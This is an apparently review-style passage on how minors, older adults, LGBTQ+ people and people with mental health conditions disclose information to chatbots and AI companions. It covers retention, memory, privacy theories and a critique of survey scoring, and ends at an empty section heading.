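# Privacy and Disclosure to AI Systems among Minors, Older Adults, LGBTQ+ People and People with Mental Health Conditions

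## The four groups and what happens to information given to an AI system

People share a good deal about themselves with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with AI companions (chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant), and with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Researchers study what people tell these systems, what they hold back, and what they expect to happen to the information afterwards. Much of this research concerns minors, older adults, LGBTQ+ people and people with mental health conditions. A recurring difficulty is that the people with the most to gain from a confidant that does not judge them may also have the most to lose if others learn what they said.

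Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One respondent, who was not yet out, had asked a chatbot how sexual orientation might change after transitioning. Another, who otherwise liked chatbots, would not discuss his gender or orientation with one because he feared leaving a record that a government could use to hunt for transgender people. Hobbs and colleagues attribute both choices to a wish to avoid exposure, and point out that people who are not yet out risk the most from a breach. A leak could out them, disclosing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. The argument rests on a handful of written answers rather than counted cases of harm.

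Researchers have measured the gain more directly for mental health. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) asked 395 users of Ash, an emotional support chatbot, how much it could help them. People whose written comments about therapy mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose comments did not. That difference explains only about 3% of the variation in ratings, everyone in the sample already used Ash, and two of the four authors work for its maker. Still, interviews suggest a similar benefit. A participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, could raise sexual anxiety with a chatbot but found the thought of telling a counsellor deeply embarrassing. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), 26% of respondents who had turned to a chatbot in a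 crisis had not wanted to burden another person.

A leaked medical record may lead to discrimination or the loss of a relationship for a person living with HIV, while a leak about a condition without stigma would do much less harm (Sannon and Forte, 2022, *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*).

### The path of one sentence

Suppose a sixteen-year-old types "I think I'm gay and my parents don't know" into a general-purpose chatbot. The app sends the sentence to the company's servers, a model produces a reply, and the company normally saves both in the user's account. Anyone who can open the account can read them, and on a family tablet that may include a parent. In *SoK*, Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) reviewed 85 papers on people who face heightened risks online and found several populations that lack the private devices and accounts designers often assume people have.

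If the teenager deletes the chat, the company deletes its own copy later, or sometimes not at all. OpenAI, for instance, erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

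Human reviewers also read some conversations to rate the model's answers or look into suspected abuse. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, then keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. Removing the account name helps less when the chat itself mentions a school or a friend. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from chats that Meta's contractors had reviewed.

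Developers also use conversations to train models, adjusting a model's internal numbers so that later versions answer better. King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to do this with consumer chats by default. A trained model can memorise text and reproduce it later, and developers do not yet have a practical way to remove a single sentence. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users for *Hoovered up as a data point* and found that many thought a model could later unlearn their information.

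An AI system with memory picks facts out of past conversations, stores them as notes and supplies the relevant ones to the model when the user comes back. If a teenager has mentioned their sexual orientation, a question months later about what to wear to a school dance might bring an answer that reveals it to a parent looking at the screen. Users have trouble understanding how memory works. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people about these stored notes, which the system looks up using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some believed that memory lasted only as long as the chat, and others that it went straight into the model's training data.

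The user can also spread the sentence by sharing the chat. A shared link creates a copy outside the account, and search engines could index some shared ChatGPT conversations until OpenAI withdrew the feature after a public backlash. Finally, police or an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain the sentence by searching a phone, serving a subpoena or demanding records before trial, and a company may report a conversation on its own initiative. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that a Washington Post review had found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal confidentiality that covers those with a lawyer, doctor or therapist.

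Several of these steps have names in privacy scholarship. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) applies to chatbots a list of harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove drew up in 2006. On that list, "secondary use" means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and "aggregation" means combining information about a person from various sources.

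### Disclosure, inference, expectation and trust

Self-disclosure means telling a system something about oneself, whether the person volunteers it or the system asks. A woman who asks for a cake recipe and mentions that she has diabetes has disclosed a health condition. Inference means working out a fact that the person never stated. If a man asks how often people on lithium need blood tests, a person or program reading the chat could conclude that he probably has bipolar disorder. Both can happen in a conversation, and King and colleagues observe that a chat about someone's health may reveal the cause of a condition as well as the diagnosis, for example that a person contracted HIV through drug use, whereas a form would record only the diagnosis.

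A privacy expectation is what a person believes will, or should, happen to information after sharing it. What people think will happen can differ from what they think should happen. One student deletes a chat about exam stress and assumes that the company has erased it, while another thinks the company should erase it but doubts that it does. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone or something without being able to check. People can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company with their information. A retired man, for example, may trust a chatbot's explanation of his blood test but refuse to give the company his real name.

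Social privacy is privacy from people one knows, such as parents, partners, carers or classmates. A girl who clears her chat history before lending her laptop to her brother is protecting it. Institutional privacy is privacy from companies, governments, courts and insurers. A man protects it when he leaves his diagnosis out of a chat in case an insurer sees it. This distinction makes the answers that Hobbs and colleagues collected look less contradictory. Some respondents found a chatbot more private than a person, while others worried about who held their data. Both could be right, since the first group was thinking of friends and family and the second of companies and the state. Losing one kind of privacy can also mean losing the other, as when a relative reads a court filing.

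### Who belongs to each group

Minors are people under 18. Studies of teenagers commonly cover ages 13 to 17, and most of the developers that King and colleagues examined let people open accounts at 13. A company may not know a user's real age, because users can often get around its age checks.

"Older adult" has no agreed minimum age. Studies commonly begin at 60 or 65, but Stamatis and colleagues grouped everyone aged 55 and over together for their analysis. Of the 89 people in that group, 25 were 65 or over, including three who were 75 or over, so the findings about older users are mostly about people aged 55 to 64.

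Researchers usually establish LGBTQ+ identity by asking. Hobbs and colleagues let respondents choose several labels for gender and sexuality, and 21 of the 73 identified as transgender. Self-identification respects people's own accounts of themselves, but it probably undercounts people who are unsure of their identity or unwilling to disclose it, even on an anonymous form. Some of them may end up in the comparison group. Attitudes also differ among LGBTQ+ people, with transgender respondents in this survey feeling much less positive about chatbots than other LGBTQ+ respondents.

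People with mental health conditions are the hardest group to define, because studies variously rely on a clinician's diagnosis, a self-reported diagnosis, a score on a symptom questionnaire, or use of a support service. The Ash survey relied on use of a support service. About three quarters of its respondents had seen a mental health professional, but people can do so without having a condition, and some of the other respondents may well have had an undiagnosed one.

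Some people belong to more than one of these groups, which changes their risk. Warford and colleagues list ten circumstances that raise a person's exposure to digital harm, including stigma and reliance on a third party, and describe how these can combine. An LGBTQ+ teenager may face stigma from some of the people who pay for their phone. An older adult with depression may want to hide low moods from a daughter who set up the tablet and knows the password. The daughter is a care partner, someone who helps an older or ill person manage daily life, and losing her help may be worse than losing privacy. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* traced their distress to being LGBTQ+, so a conversation about the crisis was bound to touch on their identity too.

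Studies that recruit from one group capture little of the overlap between groups. Hobbs and colleagues admitted only adults, and just one respondent was over 54, so their study included no LGBTQ+ minors and almost no older LGBTQ+ people.

### The dispute over "vulnerable"

Laws, ethics codes and product rules often call such groups vulnerable. Malgieri and Niklas (2020), in *Vulnerable data subjects*, describe how research ethics came to require special treatment for groups that researchers could easily exploit. Used this way, the word describes a kind of person. Critics answered that the label stigmatises, and theorists such as the legal scholar Martha Fineman proposed treating vulnerability as a condition that everybody shares. Others objected that treating it as universal can hide the injustice that particular groups suffer. Malgieri and Niklas adopt the bioethicist Florencia Luna's middle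 position that everyone is vulnerable, but circumstances put more layers of vulnerability on some people than on others, and those layers can be removed.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, extend the dispute to chatbots. They argue that a list of protected groups can never be complete and that its categories conflict. For example, it is unclear whether a 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving a spouse should fall under the rules for older, ill or isolated people. They also argue that people can be vulnerable for a time, such as after a divorce or a lost job, while a label set at registration doesn't change. The paper proposes that systems respond instead to a "vulnerability situation", meaning the combination of a user's state, the topic, the pattern of the relationship and the product's features.

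They make an exception for minors. Their main worry there is that a chatbot shapes what a child expects of relationships before the child can question it. This harm may leave no trace in the conversation, in which case the child's age is the only warning available.

The situational approach also creates a privacy problem, because a system that adjusts to distress has to infer it from sensitive messages. Xu and colleagues try to limit the harm by ruling out diagnoses and lasting classifications, but a company would still have to process the messages to comply. The group label can also limit research. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how overprotection can exclude people with mental illness from studies, which leaves less evidence about the people the label was supposed to protect.

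A person's privacy risk usually depends more on their situation than on which group they belong to. The sixteen-year-old in the example is exposed because parents control the tablet and may react badly. The same sentence from a man of thirty who lives openly with his husband would reveal nothing his neighbours don't already know, but it could put him in prison if he lived in a country that prosecutes homosexuality. The harm in these cases comes from dependence, stigma and legal exposure, and a person can be free of one and still subject to another.

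### What each kind of study can show

A survey asks many people the same questions, so it can estimate how common a belief is and compare groups if it reaches enough people in each. But it records what people report about themselves, and Malki and colleagues note that earlier work often found a gap between what people say they would disclose and what they do disclose. Interviews bring out reasoning that a questionnaire would miss, such as the mistaken ideas about AI memory that Zhang and colleagues heard, but interviews with 18 people aged 19 to 27 cannot show how common those ideas are.

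*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or join a control group for three weeks, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the chatbot. Researchers cannot randomly assign age or sexual orientation, so comparisons between groups defined by those traits remain correlational even within an experiment. The study also divided its chatbot users into "vulnerable" and "non-vulnerable" groups, based on a combination of mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem and other measures. It found no significant difference in how much the chatbot had affected their social lives, but this does not establish that the two groups were alike.

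Logs of real conversations show what people typed, without the distortions that memory and embarrassment introduce into survey answers, but not what they decided against typing. Logs also seldom state who the users are, so researchers have to code this from the text. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, rates vulnerability by the user's present state. Someone who mentions lingering anxiety after a car crash, and good progress with a therapist, is rated "none". A survey that asked about past or present mental health conditions might well count the same person as having one.

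## Theories of why people disclose or hold back

Researchers have four main explanations for why people disclose some things and hold back others. Contextual integrity starts from the norms of a setting, and communication privacy management from the rules people make for those they confide in. In the privacy calculus, people weigh expected benefits against expected risks. Psychologists who study stigma see silence as a way for people to protect themselves. All four explanations are older than ChatGPT, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

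### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people should gather and share information only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. By this definition, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because doctors are supposed to hear about symptoms.

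Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, the subject's consent, a parent's consent, sale or legal compulsion. If a 16-year-old tells three listeners that he is gay, he is the sender and the subject each time, but the recipient changes and the transmission principle may too.

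| Parameter | A friend | A school counsellor | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The teenager | The teenager | The teenager |
| Subject | The teenager | The teenager | The teenager |
| Type of information | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation |
| Recipient | Someone his own age | A member of staff in a professional role | The company that runs it, and anyone it lets see the chat |
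| Condition | In confidence, often in exchange for the friend's own secrets | In confidence, except in serious danger or where law or school rules require otherwise | The terms he accepted when he signed up |

A friend who tells the class something shared in confidence has broken a norm, and so has a counsellor who mentions it to a colleague over lunch. It is much harder to say what would count as a breach by a chatbot company, since few people share a settled idea of what the company owes them. Sorting information only into "sensitive" and "not sensitive" misses these differences, because the information is the same in all three cases.

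Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that "context" should mean a social domain such as health or education, rather than a technology, an industry or a business model. If the business model set the context, a company's habits would decide what its users could expect. On that view, a chatbot used for counselling should arguably follow the norms of counselling. But the same teenager may ask it about algebra, then about a boy in his class, then about algebra again, and it isn't obvious when the norms should change.

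Nissenbaum evaluates existing norms rather than assuming they are right. She asks whose interests a flow of information serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it helps the setting achieve its purpose. For example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, so confidentiality serves medicine as well as the patient. She also concedes that critics may see long-standing norms as serving the powerful. This concern applies to minors, because parents are the ones who benefit from a norm that lets them read everything.

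Inference is harder to fit into theories of disclosure, because a person may never have shared the information that is inferred. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest remarks that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. A party guest later hears a man say that he was the first person to confess to that priest. Neither statement alone reveals that the man confessed to murder, but together they do. A company that holds months of someone's chats has far more such statements to combine.

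### Communication privacy management

Petronio and Child (2020) explain in *Conceptualization and Operationalization* that people believe they own their private information, and that anyone they tell becomes an "authorised co-owner". The owner expects the co-owner to follow rules about who else may know, how much they may hear, and how far the co-owner may decide such things alone. Saying "Don't tell anybody, but" sets one of these rules. When a co-owner breaks the rules, or the two never agreed on them, the result is "turbulence", and owners often respond by tightening their rules.

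Petronio and Child describe a study by Campbell-Salome of young women covered by their parents' health insurance. The women accepted that their parents, as policyholders, had some right to information about their care. They still delayed care, paid for covered services themselves and deceived their parents, because they feared their parents would learn they had used stigmatised services. Many teenagers and some older adults are in a similar position with AI products, since a relative may pay for the account or have set up the device.

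It is unclear who co-owns what is said in a chat. A teenager can ask a chatbot to keep a secret, and it may well produce a promise, but the company has agreed only to its own terms. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who used AI companions such as Replika and found that they applied privacy rules for a confidant and for a company at the same time. One found it easier to confide in Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Another shared sexual matters but held back their deepest secrets. Participants were also wary of the company, and many felt they had little control over what it did with their data. The company behind an AI companion provides both the confidant and the platform, whereas a human friend on social media is separate from the platform.

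Shared norms and a person's own rules can differ on whether a disclosure is acceptable. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2026), Guo, Xu and colleagues took 60 situations in which someone passes on private information against accepted norms, and wrote nine versions of each message, from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully named. They asked 169 people which versions were acceptable. One participant imagined a friend's AI agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma, and accepted the vague versions but rejected the detailed ones. A system that followed only the general norm would have blocked the vague versions too.

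### The privacy calculus and its critics

According to the privacy calculus, people disclose when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, tested a version on 369 respondents, setting beliefs about risk against confidence and the attraction of the service to explain whether people intended to give personal information online. The economist Alessandro Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, wrote the decision out as a formula:

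$$\max_d U_t = \delta\big(v_E(a),\, p^d(a)\big) + \gamma\big(v_E(t),\, p^d(t)\big) - c^d_t$$

Here *d* is the technology a person chooses, such as an ordinary chat, a temporary chat or no chat. The first term combines the expected value of keeping the information private, *v<sub>E</sub>(a)*, with the probability that it stays private under that choice. The second term combines the expected value of the exchange, such as getting advice, with the probability of completing it. The functions δ and γ stand for how much the person cares about privacy and the exchange, respectively, and *c* is the cost of using the technology.

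Acquisti wrote the formula to argue that nobody could use it. People often cannot see an invasion of privacy until it does damage, so they cannot estimate the risk. Even with all the facts, they could not work out the probabilities. They also favour immediate rewards over distant losses and underrate risks that build up. Acquisti compares them to young smokers, who know that smoking is dangerous but do not grasp how the small risk of each cigarette accumulates. Someone who mentions a town, then a job, then a diagnosis in separate chats may be making the same mistake. Knijnenburg, Raybourn and colleagues (2017) note in *Death to the Privacy Calculus?* that many researchers have found privacy decisions "often anything but calculated".

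Defenders of the privacy calculus reply that it requires only a rough weighing of the risks people perceive, even if those perceptions are mistaken. This seems right for predicting behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that interviewees weighed the convenience of chatbot memory against leaks and profiling, even though several misunderstood how memory worked. But someone who talks freely because they think memory ends with the chat has not accepted the risk of permanent storage. The model may therefore predict disclosure correctly without showing whether the person would have agreed to what happened to their information afterwards.

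The attitude–behaviour gap is the difference between the concern people state about privacy and the information they give. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. One explanation is that people know better but are tempted by the immediate reward. Cofone instead attributes the gap to uncertainty, because people cannot tell what will happen to their data and so have nothing definite to act on.

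Cofone ran an online experiment to test whether people disclose because of weak self-control or because they are unsure of the risk. People who fear their own weakness should want to commit themselves in advance, whereas people who are unsure of the risk should want to be able to change their minds. Participants' choices favoured flexibility. Cofone concludes that the law should make data practices clearer and let people withdraw earlier disclosures, but Acquisti had concluded that more information would not be enough. Both may be right about different situations, since a lonely person talking to an AI companion late at night probably faces more temptation to disclose than a participant in an online experiment.

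Part of the gap may also come from poor measurement. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 studies of the calculus. In 24 of them, perceived costs did not significantly predict disclosure, and 16 of those 24 had measured a kind of cost that did not match the kind of disclosure. For example, worry about a company's data collection may be a poor predictor of what someone hides from their mother. Only 25 of the 95 studies with significant results had such a mismatch. Counting significant results is a crude method, because a large sample can make a tiny effect significant. Most of the studies also measured what people intended or were willing to disclose, which may differ from what they do disclose.

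### Stigma and minority stress

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished people whose stigmatised trait others already know about from people who can still hide it and must keep deciding whom to tell. In *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations* (2003), the psychologist Ilan Meyer described this hiding as one source of minority stress, the additional stress that members of a stigmatised minority face because of their social position. Other sources include violence, discrimination, the expectation of rejection, and prejudice against their own group that people have absorbed.

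Concealment lowers the chance of an attack or a break with family, but the person has to stay on guard and may lose the support of others like them. Pachankis, Mahon and colleagues (2020), in *Sexual Orientation Concealment and Mental Health*, combined 193 studies and found that people who concealed their orientation had slightly more problems such as depression and anxiety, and slightly fewer problems with alcohol and drugs. These are correlations, so depression may also lead people to conceal more.

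LGBTQ+ young people have to decide whether to disclose their identity in every new setting. Fish, Paceley and colleagues (2025), in *Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, Transgender, Queer, and Questioning Youths' Disclosure*, analysed 42 chat transcripts from a national support platform, with 206 participants. Participants described considering whether they were ready and how their family, school and community would respond. All of them had already found a support service, so the study probably missed the most isolated young people.

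Bruce Link and colleagues (1989) gave a similar account of mental illness in *A Modified Labeling Theory Approach to Mental Disorders*. People learn early what others think of psychiatric patients, so those who later receive a diagnosis expect rejection and may respond with secrecy or withdrawal. A chatbot seems to offer a way around this, because a person can ask it for support without telling anyone they know.

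### Telling a machine

People disclosed sensitive information to computers long before language models existed. *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (Turner, Ku and colleagues, 1998) randomly assigned 1,690 teenage boys and young men in an American survey to answer on paper or on a computer that played the questions through headphones. Reports of sex with another male were at least three times as common on the computer. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 studies and found that people disclosed more on computers, especially on sensitive questions and compared with face-to-face interviews.

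Most of the advantage computers have in eliciting disclosure seems to come from removing the human interviewer. Richman, Kiesler and colleagues (1999) found that, overall, people shaded their answers to look good about as much on computer questionnaires as on paper ones. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) used the same on-screen interviewer throughout but told some participants that it was automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing and showed more sadness.

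A machine can lose this advantage by becoming more like a person. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) found that people gave more flattering answers about themselves to a chatbot whose replies fitted the conversation better. The replies of modern chatbots fit very well, so the older results may overstate these chatbots' advantage, although Chiu and Foote's interviewees still felt free from judgement. Researchers had also promised the early participants confidentiality, a promise that users of a commercial product don't have.

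### What the accounts predict

Each account yields a prediction for each group that a survey or experiment could test.

| Group | Contextual integrity | Communication privacy management | Privacy calculus | Stigma and minority stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | They object more to parents seeing chats about sex than chats about homework | They tell less on an account that a parent can open | They tell less after a believable warning about data use | They hide topics that could bring ridicule or rejection, and talk freely about the rest |
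| Older adults | They accept health details going to a doctor and reject the same details going to an insurer | They tell more once they have agreed with a care partner what that person may see | Those who get the most practical help tell the most, at equal levels of concern | They hide memory lapses more than high blood pressure |
| LGBTQ+ people | They object to a company passing on an orientation it inferred as much as one they stated | Those whom someone has outed set stricter rules afterwards | They tell less when a new law raises the danger | Those who are not out gain the most from telling a chatbot instead of a person |
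| People with mental health conditions | They expect more confidentiality from a "therapy" chatbot than from a general-purpose one | They tell less after a chatbot unexpectedly brings up an old disclosure | Those who cannot afford a therapist tell more | Those who expect the most rejection show the largest preference for a machine |

The theories conflict most clearly over warnings. If a chatbot displays a notice that staff may read the conversation, privacy calculus theory predicts that people will say less, and that those who continue have accepted the loss of privacy in exchange for the benefits. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, disputes that continuing amounts to acceptance. She argues that nobody can grasp all the relevant facts when agreeing, so norms have to limit what companies may collect and share. If she is right, people who read the notice and continued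 will still object when they learn that someone read the chat.

Privacy calculus and stigma theories also make different predictions about people who are not yet out. They have the most to lose from a leak, which suggests caution, but the fewest people to talk to, which suggests disclosure. In Hobbs and colleagues' study, one respondent who was not out had asked a chatbot about orientation, while a man who feared the government would not. Studies need separate questions about social and institutional privacy, because questions about "privacy concern" alone would not distinguish these two cases.

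The two theories also differ on parental supervision. Under contextual integrity, a child has less reason to object if the family accepts that parents may supervise the child's messages. Petronio's theory suggests that a teenager could accept that right and still open a second account, much as the young women on their parents' insurance paid for their own care.

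## Surveys comparing LGBTQ+, older and other adult chatbot users

Three recent surveys asked the same questions of adult chatbot users in different groups, so their answers can be compared. Malki and colleagues compared age groups among their British respondents. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) compared age groups and sexual orientations in the United States. Hobbs and colleagues compared how LGBTQ+ people and others use chatbots for personal advice.

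| Survey | Respondents | LGBTQ+ | Aged 45 or over | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malki and colleagues | 211 in the UK | Not compared | 59 | Paid research panel |
| Gumusel and colleagues | 267 in the US | 92, by sexual orientation | 46 | Unpaid, through social media and acquaintances |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 73 in 17 countries | 60 | 4 | Paid research panel |

None of these samples is representative, and all three lean towards young people with degrees. Of the 267 Americans in Gumusel and colleagues' survey, 61% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 23% of the national population, and 225 had at least a bachelor's degree. All participants were 18 or over, so the results may not hold for LGBTQ+ minors.

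### How wary users are in general

Gumusel and colleagues asked how comfortable people were sharing personal information with a chatbot, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable). The average was 2.18, and about 40% chose the lowest score. Confidence that chatbots handle data securely and responsibly was lower, at 1.98. On similar scales, respondents tended not to review privacy policies (2.38) or feel well informed (2.30).

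The British respondents had taken an average of 1.4 of the eight protective steps that Malki and colleagues listed. About 31% had deleted their chat history, 27% had removed sensitive details from a prompt and 24% had read the privacy policy. Only 7% had opted out of letting the company train models on their chats, and fewer than a third knew that they could. Of all respondents, 36% wrongly thought that opting out also removed what a model had already learned from them.

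People's concern depended on who would get the information and why. Malki and colleagues asked participants about ten situations. For a company training its models on chats, 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned, and 54% felt the same about the authorities using a chat as evidence in a criminal investigation. But 59% were quite or very concerned about a company predicting someone's finances from their chats and selling the prediction to credit agencies. Contextual integrity would predict this, since the chat stays the same and only the recipient and purpose change. Some of the concern was probably new, because 91% thought it plausible that a company's staff read chats but only 40% had heard of it before.

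Both research teams also asked what people would keep back.

| Information | British users "not at all willing" to share it | American users who ticked it as something they hesitate to share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or credit card details | 93% | 95% |
| Contact details | 66% | 83% (phone number), 81% (postal address) |
| Health or medical information | 21% | 70% |
| Budget or income | 28% | 29% |
| Religion | 17% (with political affiliation) | 19% |
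| Sexual orientation | 14% | 19% |

The health figures differ widely, probably in large part because the questions were worded differently. Malki and colleagues told people to assume that the information was relevant to their task, because people in a pilot had struggled to rate their willingness without a reason to share. Gumusel and colleagues gave no such context. Someone who would not volunteer a diagnosis may well mention it when asking whether two medicines are safe together.

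Sexual orientation appears to be one of the easier things to share in both countries. This is weak evidence about LGBTQ+ people, because straight people risk nothing by telling a chatbot their orientation. Two thirds of the American respondents were heterosexual, and Malki and colleagues did not analyse answers by respondents' orientation.

### Whether LGBTQ+ and older users see less risk

Gumusel and colleagues report that LGBTQ+ respondents saw less privacy risk in chatbots than heterosexual respondents did, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. They suggest that LGBTQ+ people may know more about protecting their privacy or place more trust in technology. They also report that people aged 35 to 44 saw less risk than those aged 18 to 24, by 0.47 points, as did people aged 55 or over, by 0.41 points.

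The direction of these results is uncertain because the scale combines one statement about being concerned, where agreement indicates perceived risk, with four where agreement indicates perceived safety, such as that chatbots show a commitment to safeguarding privacy. Researchers normally reverse the scores on statements like these four before averaging, so that 5 becomes 1, but Gumusel and colleagues do not mention doing this.

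The meaning of a low score depends on whether the scores were reversed. With reversal, a very worried person who gives 5 to the concern statement and 1 to each of the others averages 5, the highest possible risk score. Without it, that person averages 1.8, while a completely trusting person averages 4.2. If the scores were not reversed, a low score mostly meant low trust, and LGBTQ+ and older respondents were more suspicious of chatbots than other respondents.

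The paper's other numbers don't show whether the researchers reversed the scores for the trust statements. The scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77, which measures how closely answers to the different statements move together, but four trust statements could produce that figure even if answers to the fifth statement moved in the opposite direction. The researchers do seem to have reversed a different question without saying so. The paper describes answers about adjusting privacy settings as running from 1 (very likely) to 5 (very unlikely), but the average it gives, 3.19, matches its percentages only if 5 means very likely. So they may have reversed the trust statements too. The heaviest users scored higher on the risk scale. They also felt better informed, which suggests trust, but were more likely to adjust their settings, which suggests worry.

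Until its scoring is clarified, this survey is not reliable evidence that LGBTQ+ or older people worry less. The comfort result is easier to interpret because it comes from a single question with an obvious direction. Gumusel and colleagues found no significant difference in comfort by sexual orientation, age or gender. With 92 LGBTQ+ and 175 heterosexual respondents and such widely spread answers, the survey could easily have missed a real gap of about 0.3 points, but probably not a large one.

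### Whether LGBTQ+ users share more

The same paper reports that LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely to share their social security number, income, postal address and computer information such as passwords. This would be surprising, since LGBTQ+ people have more to fear from exposure, and it probably comes from misreading the data.

The questionnaire asks people to tick the kinds of information they are "most hesitant to share", so a tick means reluctance. Gumusel and colleagues interpret ticks that way for credit card numbers, which 95% ticked. But on a second list, of favourite things, they interpret ticks as willingness, and conclude that people were fairly happy to share a favourite family member (35%) but less happy to share a favourite snack (5%). Reading these ticks as reluctance makes much more sense, since naming a relative gives away more than naming a snack. Gumusel and colleagues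 also take the 59% who ticked "none" on that list to be people who would not hesitate to share any of it, which is consistent with a tick meaning reluctance.

A separate problem is that the paper's reported regression coefficients are almost certainly odds ratios. For LGBTQ+ respondents, they are 6.80 for the social security number, 2.39 for income, 0.40 for postal address and 0.19 for computer information. In the usual kind of regression for yes-or-no answers, a coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an answer in two groups. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, a higher number means the answer is more likely in the first group, and a lower number means it is less likely. Read as a logarithm, 6.80 would make the odds about 900 times higher among LGBTQ+ respondents, and the 53.95 reported for education among people aged 55 or over would make them more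 than 10<sup>23</sup> times higher. None of the coefficients for types of information is negative, as the logarithm of an odds ratio below 1 would be.

If so, the four results point in different directions, with two above 1 and two below. Gumusel and colleagues describe all four as "more likely", although they describe values below 1 as "less likely" when discussing people's experience with chatbots. If the model predicts ticks, LGBTQ+ respondents were more hesitant about their social security number and income, and less hesitant about their address and computer information. If they coded the answers the other way round, all four results reverse. Either way, LGBTQ+ respondents were not consistently more willing to share.

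The individual results are also fragile. The one for social security numbers depends on the 23 people in the whole sample who left that box unticked. The paper tests 17 kinds of information against many characteristics and mentions no correction for the number of tests, so chance alone would have produced some significant results. It also does not report a difference between LGBTQ+ and heterosexual respondents on sexual orientation, the item one would most expect to separate them.

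### What older users hold back

Gumusel and colleagues report that people aged 35 to 44 "disclosed more" about their sexual orientation than the youngest group (odds ratio 3.88), and that people aged 55 or over disclosed more about their income (4.28). Malki and colleagues found the opposite in Britain. Respondents aged 35 and over were less willing to share their sexual orientation than those aged 25 to 34, and those over 55 were less willing to share their budget and purchases. The two surveys would broadly agree on age if the ticks in Gumusel and colleagues' survey were read as hesitancy rather than disclosure.

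If the ticks in the American survey mean hesitancy, the two surveys no longer contradict each other, and both show older users holding back more about sexuality and money. This agreement makes it likely that older users do hold back more on both subjects, and it supports reading the ticks as hesitancy. If the risk scale was not reverse-scored, older people would also trust chatbots less, which would fit with telling them less, but this is only suggestive.

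The British age difference was fairly large. For sexual orientation, the gap was widest for people aged 45 to 54, with an odds ratio of 0.23 compared with those aged 25 to 34. If 90% of the younger group were at least slightly willing to share it, about 67% of the older group would be. The gap between women and men was about as large, with an odds ratio of 0.25, so a gap of this size was not unique to age.

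The figures for the oldest Americans are much less reliable. Only 18 people were 55 or over, and in a group that small, a few different answers tend to produce extreme odds ratios, like the 15 for gender and 54 for education. "Older" in these results also often means 35 or 45, so they may not apply to people in their seventies. A survey taken at one time also cannot separate the effects of aging from those of growing up in a particular period.

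Older British respondents held back more but knew less about some of the risks, so their caution probably doesn't come from knowing how chatbots handle data. Those over 45 were the least likely to have heard that the authorities could use chats in an investigation, or that information could remain in a model after the user deleted the original. They were also less likely to believe that a company might sell insights from someone's health questions to advertisers.

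Malki and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that older users are not cautious in every situation. One British study found that older adults rated more kinds of information as sensitive than younger adults did, but other studies found them less worried about privacy when a chatbot belonged to an official healthcare provider. The same person could hold both attitudes, as contextual integrity predicts.

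### How much LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for personal advice

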